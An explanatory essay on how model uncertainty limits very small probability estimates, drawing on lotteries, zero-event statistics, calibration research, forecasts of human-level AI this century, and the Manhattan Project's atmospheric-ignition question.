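# Very small probabilities for future events, and the model uncertainty behind them

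## What a very small probability claims

People assign a very small probability, such as one in a million or one in a billion, to an event they regard as almost certain not to happen. Engineers have given such figures for reactor meltdowns, physicists for the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider, bankers for a market crash, and forecasters for the arrival of some technology by a certain date. People use these numbers to decide whether to switch a machine on, how much to spend on a safeguard, and which dangers to ignore. Hardly anyone can check the numbers by waiting, because an event with a true chance of one in a thousand a year usually won't happen in a human lifetime, and neither will one with a true chance of one in a million a year.

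Nearly every very small probability comes from a model or an argument. For example, an analyst lists the ways a machine can break, estimates how often each occurs, and combines the estimates. The result is an *in-model probability*, the probability of the event assuming the model or argument is sound. The *overall probability* is the one a person should hold after allowing for the chance that the model or argument is wrong. The two are usually close enough to treat as the same for everyday risks, but for very small risks they can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

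*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. A few hundred forecasts are enough to test this, but far too few to test her one-in-a-million forecasts, for which perfect calibration means about one event per million forecasts. Her good record on ordinary questions is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't show whether her one-in-a-million figures should have been one in ten thousand.

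### The formula for a fallible argument

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how to get from an in-model probability to an overall one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the event and A for the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The axioms of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

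The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the in-model probability, the only one of these quantities that a risk report normally contains. P(not A) is the chance of *argument failure*, meaning a serious flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. P(X|not A) is the chance that the event happens if the argument has failed. Readers have to estimate the last two themselves, mostly by guessing.

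Rough guesses are enough to change the estimate substantially. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The sound-argument part of the formula is 0.999 times one in a billion, or about one in a billion. The failure part is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

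Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%. More work inside the same model would therefore barely change the overall probability. If refined calculations lowered the model's estimate to one in a trillion, the reader's overall probability would stay at one in a million. Even if the argument concluded that the event was impossible, making P(X|A) zero, P(X) would still be one in a million.

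The formula can also run backwards, to show what a person takes on when she states a tiny *overall* probability. Her figure can never be lower than the chance of argument failure multiplied by the chance of the event given failure. For someone who says "one in a million" and means it as her all-things-considered view, the arithmetic works out like this:

| Chance that her argument fails | Highest chance she can give the event if it does fail |
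|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose someone gives an event a one-in-a-million chance and is 90% sure of her reasoning, which is a decent level of confidence for a claim about the future. She must then hold that the event would have at most a one-in-100,000 chance even if her reasoning were wrong, and she would need a good second argument for that.

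The physicist Lisa Randall makes the point more strongly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat dangerous experiments, quotes her view that a prediction of low risk is meaningless when the assumptions under it are much less certain. "Meaningless" goes a bit far. A sound-looking argument for one in a billion does lower the overall probability, often by a lot, because it makes the event very unlikely in most of the possible cases. But it can't justify an overall probability as low as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that even a reader who gives their approach only a 10% chance of being right should move from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

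### Which estimates move

It may seem odd that extra uncertainty makes a catastrophe more likely. Why shouldn't the hidden flaw be one that had exaggerated the danger? A rearrangement of the formula gives the answer:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The overall probability equals the in-model probability plus a correction, which moves the estimate towards P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument fails. When the in-model probability is one in a billion, the correction can raise the estimate far more than it can lower it. If a flaw in the argument meant that the event was impossible, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a flaw would lower the estimate by only a tenth of a percent. The same chance of failure can raise the estimate a thousandfold, as in the example. Almost any value of P(X|not A) will be higher than one in a billion, so in practice the correction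 is upward.

Model uncertainty also lowers probabilities that are very close to one. Suppose an engineer's model gives a bridge a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of standing through the winter. With the same two guesses as before, one in a thousand for a flawed model and one in a thousand for a collapse if it is flawed, the chance of collapse rises from one in a billion to about one in a million. The chance that the bridge will stand therefore falls to about 999,999 in a million.

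Middling estimates hardly budge. Take an event with an in-model chance of 30%, from an argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and suppose that its failure would leave the event at 50–50. The overall probability is 30.02%, and no one would act differently on it. Ord and colleagues make the comparison with a single small addition of 0.001 percentage points, which turns 10% into 10.001% but doubles 0.001% to 0.002%. (A really poor argument is another matter. If it is as likely as not to fail, a 30% estimate can move a long way too.)

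The correction is still small in absolute terms, so whether it is worth considering depends on the stakes. An additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire can be ignored, but the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths.

### Theory, model and calculation

Identifying where an argument could fail helps in estimating the probability that it does. Risk analysts usually separate *model uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about whether a model's structure is right, from uncertainty about its parameter values. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too coarse because it leaves out calculation mistakes and errors in the background science, so they divide an argument into three parts instead.

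- *Theory* is the general background knowledge. Lord Kelvin worked out from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, and nobody at the time knew of radioactive decay, which heats it from within.
- A *model* applies a theory to the case in hand and fixes what to include, so that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid's path must decide whether the Earth and the asteroid are enough or whether the Sun and the other planets matter as well.
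- *Calculation* is the working-out. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a piece of Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones.

Theories and models need only be adequate, in the sense that they predict the features that matter at the precision that matters. Newton's mechanics passes that test for many purposes and fails it for electrons in an atom. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

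P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

on the assumption that slips in the sums have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model. Confidence leaks away at each step. An analyst who is 99.9% sure of each part should be about 99.7% sure of the whole, which triples the chance of failure in the earlier example and takes the overall probability from one in a million to three in a million. The model's line is also where a forgotten cause does its damage. A list of ways to fail may contain no false entry and still be too short.

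### Why a lottery's odds hold up

Tiny probabilities can still be legitimate. Ord and colleagues, crediting the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, concede that people rely on such probabilities every week when they run lotteries.

In the American lottery game Powerball, players choose five white numbers from 1 to 69 and one red number from 1 to 26 (FOX 35 Orlando, *Powerball in the UK*, 2026), which makes 292,201,338 possible tickets. Exactly 320 of them match the red ball and four of the five white balls, because there are five ways to choose the missed ball and 64 wrong numbers to put in its place. The chance of holding one of these tickets is therefore about 1 in 913,129. *Prizes Chances*, the Pennsylvania state lottery's prize table, gives the same figure for the $50,000 prize. This is close to one in a million, and anyone can work it out by hand from the rules of the game.

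The counting is sound only if every combination has the same chance, and people can test that. In the original UK National Lottery, players picked six numbers out of 49, so a ticket had one chance in 13,983,816 of a jackpot share. Haigh (1997), in *The Statistics of the National Lottery*, checked the first 96 draws and found them consistent with random drawing, both in how often each number came up and in how long it took to reappear. Ninety-six draws are far too few to check directly how often a particular ticket wins the jackpot. But the jackpot probability is a product of much larger probabilities, which can be tested with far fewer draws. The 96 draws produced 576 balls, about twelve appearances for each number, which is enough for a fair test of the machine.

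Sales provide a second check. With 65 million tickets sold in a week, there should be about five jackpot winners, as Times Higher Education explained in a report on Haigh's work. In January 1995, in the lottery's ninth week, there were 133. If players chose their numbers independently and at random, the chance of so many winners would be less than one in 10^130. Haigh (2004) noticed in *The UK National Lottery* that the winning numbers lay on separate rows of the ticket and away from its outside columns, as if players had run a pencil down the middle while swerving a little from side to side. The players thought they were choosing at random. The odds for a single ticket were correct, but the odds for the number of winners relied on the false assumption that players choose independently and at random.

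Lottery draws can go wrong as well. Eddie Tipton, a programmer at the association that supplied number-picking computers to lotteries in 33 American states, admitted to installing code that produced predictable numbers on certain days. According to Associated Press' *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*, he gave the numbers to his brother and a friend, among others, and cheated four states out of $2.2 million. This was an argument failure in the strict sense, because the assumption of a random draw was false and the advertised odds therefore did not apply to Tipton's brother.

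The odds were still about right for a stranger who bought a ticket on the same day. A rigged draw has one winning combination, just as an honest one does, and nothing connected the stranger's choice to it. In the formula, P(X|not A) was about equal to P(X|A), so the correction was close to zero. Only one of the millions of combinations can win, so their chances must add up to one however the draw works, and a ticket bought without inside knowledge has no more than an average chance. Most estimates of catastrophe have no such constraint. If the safety argument for a reactor fails, the chance of a meltdown may be one in a thousand or one in three.

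### What a clean record can prove

Where no counting argument exists, people often infer that an event must be very rare because it has never happened. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate quickly how small a probability such a record supports. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published the rule under that name in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

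If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good above about 30 trials and still reasonable at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact value is 14%.

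Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the surgeons had reported a patient dying or losing a limb because of a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were still compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

Supporting an upper bound of one in a million from experience alone takes about three million trials in which the event doesn't occur, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion. A century without a given kind of disaster supports an annual bound of about 3%. If the forecaster from earlier makes a thousand forecasts at one in a million and none of the events occurs, her record shows only that such events happen less than about 0.3% of the time. The trials also have to be independent and alike, so three million runs under gentle conditions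 give little information about a run under harsh ones.

The rule gives 3/n as a ceiling on the risk, not as its most likely value. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a working estimate after n trials without an event. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without a cardiac arrest, so the ceiling is 3% and their estimate is 0.4%. By their formula, 400,000 clean trials would be enough for an estimate of one in a million. Those trials would still be compatible with a risk more than seven times as high, so anyone who needs assurance rather than a best guess would still need three million clean trials.

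Another objection to the ceiling is that it ignores everything people know apart from the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on Bayesian methods, advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Because cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, it recommends putting all the available information into the estimate. For example, if a particular combination had failed to come up in those first 96 draws of the UK lottery, the rule of three would have put its chance at no more than about 3% per draw. The far smaller figure of one in 14 million came from knowing how the machine worked.

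If an event can happen only once, forecasters can't estimate its probability by counting repeated trials, and they usually can't calculate it from a known mechanism, as they could for a lottery machine. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a model of great disasters also predicts how often minor ones occur, comparing those predictions with the record may help. Without such a check, a forecaster who gives a probability of one in a million is relying on an argument, and on a correct judgment of how likely the event would be if that argument were wrong.

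## One in a million for human-level AI this century

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, published an online calculator to help people work out how much to worry about artificial intelligence. Users estimated the probability that dangerous superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) would exist within a century by choosing from a menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%. Some users objected that the lowest option was too high. One commenter found it ridiculous and put the chance of AI merely reaching human level this century at "very very low, maybe 1 in a million or less".

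The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same year in an essay on overconfidence. The commenter's number depended on a forecast of how technology would develop over the next 85 years, not on a counting argument like the one behind a lottery's odds. Alexander doubted that anyone could be that confident in such a forecast.

### A million predictions and one mistake

Alexander interprets the number as being wrong about once in a million equally confident statements. These statements should be about as hard as the original, for example that nobody will find a simple geoengineering fix for global warming this century, or that nobody will prove P = NP, a conjecture in computer science that most experts think is false. If the commenter wrote 25 statements to a page, a million would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace* (about 1,500 pages), with about one mistake in the whole set.

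He would make one mistake on average. If the statements were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being false, he would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes, a 37% chance of making exactly one, and a 26% chance of making two or more. Two false predictions in the 27 volumes would therefore be weak evidence against the one-in-a-million figure, but twenty would be very strong evidence.

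Yudkowsky had already used this device in *Infinite Certainty*, where he estimates that saying a million statements aloud, one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, would take about a year. Alexander also turns it into a bet, where the speaker wins a dollar for each one-in-a-million claim he gets right and pays a million dollars for each he gets wrong. Most people would take that bet on tomorrow's sunrise, but they might not take it on the claim that human-level AI won't arrive this century.

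### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Alexander's evidence that people can't reach this standard comes from psychology. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a series of experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein conducted in 1977 on people who were virtually certain of an answer. In studies of this type, participants choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state how sure they are. The experimenters then count the wrong answers at each level of confidence. Alexander reports these results:

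| Stated chance of being wrong | Share of answers that were wrong | Errors for every one expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 20% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 50,000 |

The participants did better than guessing, which would have made half their answers wrong, and they made fewer errors when they claimed more certainty. But from the top row to the bottom, the stated chance of error falls by a factor of 10,000, while the real error rate falls only by a factor of four.

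Replacing the commenter's one in a million with 5% would be a mistake. When a question has only two possible answers, a person who misremembers a fact can easily pick the false one. But someone who says a lottery ticket won't win the jackpot is almost certain to be right, even if his reasoning is muddled, because nearly every ticket loses. Difficulty also matters. People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones, and researchers can make overconfidence shrink or even reverse by choosing different questions.

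According to the same textbook, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them get regular feedback on their judgments. Nobody gets regular feedback on predictions about the next hundred years, so this exception doesn't apply to the commenter.

Later, less formal evidence points in the same direction as the laboratory results. BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, gave its readers a ten-question quiz and found that those who said they were 100% sure of an answer were wrong 15% of the time. Alexander cites a survey of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Of some 1,400 respondents, about 80 were at least 99.9% certain that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that they don't. One group must be wrong, so at least 80 of these 250 people were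 mistaken, an error rate of 32% or more where they expected 0.1% or less. Unlike the trivia quizzes, the survey asked about a disputed scientific question without a known answer, so it more closely resembles the dispute about AI.

### Inventions that experts ruled out

Alexander argues that confident claims that a technology will not arrive have an especially poor record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande declared a hot-air balloon impossible less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers launched one.

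People remember these remarks because they were so wrong. They don't collect correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual-motion machines, so we can't tell from these examples how often experts are wrong when they rule something out. Rutherford, Wright and Lalande also didn't attach probabilities to their claims. Still, a few failures are enough to cast doubt on a figure as low as one in a million. For three such errors to fit that rate, experts would have to have made about three million comparable claims. Even if they had made 3,000, which seems generous, the error rate would be one in a thousand.

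Alexander also points to a 2014 survey in which highly cited AI researchers gave human-level AI more than a 70% chance of arriving within a century. The researchers could have been badly wrong, but suppose the commenter thought there was one chance in a thousand that 70% was about right, and gave human-level AI no chance otherwise. His overall probability would be 0.07%, which is 700 times the figure he stated.

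### Routes that the estimate has to cover

Alexander then asks how human-level AI might come about by a route the commenter hadn't considered.

His first route to human-level AI is genetic engineering. Within a few decades, people might learn to engineer children far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and tens of thousands of them might go to work on AI. If the engineering has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the resulting geniuses have a 1% chance of building human-level AI by the end of the century, then this route alone has a one in 10,000 chance, a hundred times the commenter's total for all routes.

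The second route depends on a theory about brains. Perhaps evolution had done the hard part of designing intelligence by the time it produced a rat, and the rest was mostly a matter of making the design bigger. If this has a 10% chance of being true, and researchers have a 10% chance of matching a rat's brain this century, then human-level AI has a chance of about one in a hundred. (Strictly, this also assumes that researchers who reached the rat stage would have time to scale up the result.)

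Even a reader who rejects all four guesses can see how much such a small total probability rules out, because the commenter has to keep the product of the probabilities along every route below one in a million. If he allows 1% for the genetic engineering, he can give the geniuses at most a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Alexander overstates this a little when he says the commenter has committed himself to a less than one-in-a-million chance of significantly enhancing human intelligence. The commenter could think such enhancement quite likely, as long as he was almost sure it wouldn't lead to AI.

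In Alexander's view, saying "one in a million" implies that there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that the speaker has the wrong model, has missed something or has got the sums wrong. That is a little too strict, because a flawed argument doesn't make the event certain. If the commenter was 99% sure of his reasoning, he could still reach one in a million by giving human-level AI at most a one-in-10,000 chance if that reasoning failed. The genetic route alone would account for all of that one-in-10,000 chance.

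Alexander had drawn this distinction in a 2010 post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Confidence inside an argument is the in-model probability, and confidence outside it is the overall probability. His example is a creationist who gave evolution a minuscule chance of being true. Even one in 10^25 would mean staking a thousand years of the world's economic output against a one-in-a-million chance of winning a penny. One in 10^61 would mean claiming he could make a statement about something as hard as the origin of cellular life in every Planck interval (about 10^-43 seconds) since the Big Bang and never be wrong. The creationist's actual figure was smaller still. The multiplication behind such a number may be correct, but the chance that one of its premises is false is far greater than one in 10^61. The later essay adds a bankers' estimate of one in 10^135 for an event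 that happened the following year.

### The probability of "something else"

The commenter could try to fix his estimate by adding a line for everything he hadn't thought of. Statisticians call such a line the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that something not on the list is true. It guarantees that the list is complete, but it is very hard to calculate with.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the trouble lies. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

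P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E)

The *likelihood* P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To find P(E), we multiply each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior probability and add the results. If the hypotheses include a catch-all C, this sum includes P(E|C) P(C). But C is a bundle of unknown theories, and the evidence would have a different probability under each. P(E|C) is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how plausible each theory is, and we can't calculate it because nobody has formulated the theories.

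The statisticians George Barnard, Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. Barnard held that people can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. Savage replied that they can always complete the list by adding "something else". Barnard then asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Savage admitted that such a probability was likely to be vague, but thought the approach workable as long as one could honestly regard "something else" as improbable.

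Lindley preferred to set the catch-all aside. He could give it a small prior probability, ε, and state all his other probabilities on the condition that nothing new turned up. Barnard pointed out that ε might be anything up to one, even though mathematicians use the letter for small quantities. He also objected that if he tested two pennies, considered a different list of hypotheses for each, and gave each a one-in-three chance of being unbiased, the results would not be comparable. Egon Pearson, another statistician, suggested starting out in full knowledge that the probabilities are conditional, and then "when you come to the answer you forget about it". He was presumably joking, but his suggestion fairly describes how an in-model probability comes to be treated as an overall one.

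*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how much an unlisted hypothesis can matter. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legally required precautions against salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive.

The chance of that result is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, in a careful kitchen, and 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000, in a careless one. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she should now put the chance that the kitchen is careful at about one in 3.2 million. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive whatever the kitchen was like. If she gives contamination a prior chance of only one in a thousand, its chance after five positives is about 86%. Positives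 from contaminated strips are not evidence about the kitchen, so the chance that it is careful rises from one in 3.2 million to about 43%, even though her original calculation was correct and the test results are the same.

### Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

The inspector needed a rule for adding a hypothesis that hadn't been on her list. In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony had proposed that scientists should assign probabilities only to seriously proposed hypotheses, and none to a catch-all that covers the rest. In a later account by the philosopher John Earman, the catch-all has a probability, and each new theory takes its share from that. Earman wasn't satisfied with this, because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. Wenmackers and Romeijn use a set of probability functions instead of a single one, so the catch-all has no definite probability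 for new theories to use up. Their rule keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities when a new one is added, but it lacks the usual Bayesian guarantee that someone who gathers enough evidence will converge on the true hypothesis.

Economists have arrived at a similar rule. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism* in 2013, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives its condition as

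π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Here π₀ and π₁ are a person's probabilities before and after she becomes aware of something new, and E and F are any two events she could already describe. Suppose the commenter starts at 999,999 to one against human-level AI, then hears of the genetic route and gives it a probability of one in 10,000. The odds between his two old possibilities, no AI and AI by a route he already knew, stay at 999,999 to one, but his total probability for human-level AI rises from one in a million to about 101 in a million. The rule does not determine how much probability he should give the new route, which is what he and Alexander disagree about.

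Keeping the ratios isn't always right either. The inspector's odds on a careful kitchen changed enormously when she thought of the strips, because she had to reinterpret results she already had. *Unforeseen Evidence* treats reverse Bayesianism as a special case, in which a person's awareness grows without also learning that some possibility is false. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued, with counterexamples, that rationality doesn't in general require the ratios to stay fixed.

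People can also expect to be surprised. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utity* (2024) describes how Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to awareness of unawareness, meaning people's beliefs about whether they will come across something new. Anyone forecasting to the end of the century should be almost certain that something new will come up. It is much harder to judge how far the surprises would make human-level AI more likely.

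### When a tiny probability is reasonable

Alexander accepts some tiny probabilities and explains well when they are justified. He compares a prediction to a dart. Only a superb player can claim a one-in-a-million chance of missing the red if half the target is red, but anyone can if all but a millionth of it is. A very specific claim, such as that a named person will win next week's lottery, covers only a tiny part of the target, so anyone can give it a tiny probability.

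It is hard to know how to divide up the possibilities, and the probability depends on that choice. "Either human-level AI arrives this century or it doesn't" seems to suggest a 50% chance. If the first option is divided into the eight decades from the 2020s to the 2090s, and all nine possibilities are treated as equally likely, the chance of AI becomes eight in nine. If the second option is instead divided into a thousand different obstacles, the chance drops to one in 1,001. Alexander's own example gives a probability that is too low. About 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency in 2016, so treating them as equally likely to win gives Hillary Clinton one chance in 150 million. Evidence about how elections work, such as opinion polls, defeats that argument. "Human-level AI by any route" is a broad claim, more like "a woman will be president one day" than like a single lottery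 ticket, and it stays broad however its opponents count the possibilities.

Another objection is that a general reluctance to go below one in a million leads to absurdities. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, imagines a donor who hears that a gift will save 10^50 lives. He doesn't feel confident enough to go below one in a million, so he values the gift at 10^44 lives and concludes that it beats every other charity. He is confused about the claim but ends up nearly certain about what to do. A floor also breaks the rules of probability. If two million mutually exclusive claims each get at least one in a million, their probabilities add up to at least two, when the total can't exceed one.

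Both points are sound, so being unsure is not in itself a reason to pick one in a million, or any other minimum. Karnofsky adds that someone can state an extremely low probability while having little confidence in the model behind it, so stating one needn't be arrogant. But such a number is an in-model probability, and the calculator's users had to supply an overall one, which allows for the model being wrong.

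The LessWrong post *Advancing Certainty* goes further and criticizes the million-predictions test itself. It suggests that the image may work by making people feel tired. Anyone who spent months making statements would eventually slip up, but fatigue has nothing to do with the strength of the evidence. The post proposes instead imagining a computer, programmed with one's whole model of the world, that turns the data from thousands of criminal trials into verdicts in a few seconds, and asking how many of those verdicts would be wrong. It also argues that doubts about a model need reasons, like any other belief, and that "Science has been wrong before" is a weak reason because people can study Lord Kelvin's mistakes and avoid repeating them.

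The demand for reasons is fair, and some doubts about well-tested physics don't meet it, but the calibration experiments are a good reason for doubt. The computer is a poor replacement for the 27 books because it runs one model thousands of times, so a single bad assumption could spoil every verdict without the owner noticing. Alexander's test is harder to pass because the predictions rest on different lines of reasoning.

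Readers of the post raised the lottery as a counterexample, since anybody can make a million correct statements of the form "I will not win". One concluded that people may deserve such confidence in a million similar cases, where they can calculate good odds, but not in a million unrelated ones. *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, a comment in the same debate, offers a better version of the test. Real trials include both obvious and disputed cases, so the useful skill is to sort a thousand of them into those two groups and make at most one mistake in the obvious group. That would let people keep very high confidence in much of their everyday knowledge. Human-level AI hardly seems to belong in the obvious group, since most of the researchers in that 2014 survey expected it.

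A more recent defence, *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, is by a critic of the idea that AI has at least a few percent chance of causing a catastrophe. He argues that there may always be a percent or so of doubt about small systems, but that probabilities in large ones tend towards zero or one. The chance of twenty coins all landing heads is less than one in a million, and for forty coins it is less than one in a trillion. Similarly, some properties of large random networks go from almost impossible to almost certain as a parameter crosses a threshold. He also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns.

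The coin figures are correct for fair coins tossed independently. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the coins are two-headed, the chance of twenty heads in a row is also about one in a thousand, and adding more coins won't bring it below that. Thresholds create a similar problem. When a system almost always ends up near zero or near one, a forecaster can justify a tiny probability only if he knows which side of the threshold he is on. If he is 99% sure that human-level AI lies on the impossible side, the remaining 1% chance that it doesn't is ten thousand times the commenter's estimate.

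## Igniting the atmosphere and the Castle Bravo test

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, was also interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether the heat of a fission bomb might start fusion in the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and if its nuclei fused fast enough to heat the air around them, the reaction could spread around the world.

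Unlike the forecasters of human-level AI, these physicists had a well-tested theory to calculate with, and they correctly concluded that the air would not ignite. Twelve years later, bomb designers at the Los Alamos laboratory, where several of these physicists had worked during the war, underestimated the power of the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test. It released about two and a half times the energy they had predicted.

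### The energy balance

Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, made an early estimate. In a 1991 interview, reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he recalled finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely". In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret report, LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the reaction can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it by radiation.

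The gains come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how often they lead to fusion, so the three physicists assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they touch. In a second version, they allowed for the electric repulsion that usually keeps slow nuclei apart. They assumed that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy for single particles), the energy of the most favourable outcome, in which the two nuclei become a magnesium and a helium nucleus. They also assumed that all this energy stays in the air nearby.

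Energy is lost mainly when fast electrons pass nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor". The reaction dies out if this number is above one, and they found it was above one at every temperature.

However, the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the three physicists calling this "disquieting", because the factor falls to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse.

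A bomb would also have to heat enough air. In a small fireball, the energetic particles escape before they pass on their heat. The physicists calculated that the hot region would therefore need a radius of about 57 metres. Heating that much air to 10 MeV takes more than 20,000 megatons of energy (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The first atomic bomb, which the Americans exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, released about 0.02 megatons, and the largest bomb in history, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

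Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for a distant possibility that the air could burn in a less simple way than the one they had analysed. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Other scientists did that work. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Gregory Breit and his group repeated the analysis from first principles at Teller's request and reached essentially the same conclusions, according to comments by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan also reprints. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds built a machine to fire nitrogen nuclei at each other. They found the chance of fusion too small for ignition to be a credible threat, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the nuclear facility where they worked. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory concluded that igniting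 the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains, and a bomb of at least 20 million megatons.

Bethe made a separate argument in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star, where nuclear reactions should be more frequent but are still extremely slow. He estimated that the Sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. This argument doesn't depend on the unmeasured chance that two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so an error in that number wouldn't affect it. As Ord and colleagues point out, a second, independent argument lowers the chance that every argument for safety has failed.

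### Three in a million

The best-known probability for this catastrophe comes from a 1959 feature in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl S. Buck. In 1942, Oppenheimer took Teller's worry to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project, and Compton described their talk to Buck. She wrote that Compton would not go ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

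So three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and it reads as something like an estimate only in Buck's last remark. It is unclear what calculation she meant. The 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses and never gives a probability. Bethe told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and thought this was why Compton was still troubled by the question in 1959.

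The number changed as people repeated it. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin* in 1975 as the probability the scientists had accepted. Horgan gives it as slightly less than "one in three million", which is about one-ninth of three in a million.

Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been a little more cautious soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by the time he spoke to Horgan and played down the concerns of 1945. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known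 facts for that test.

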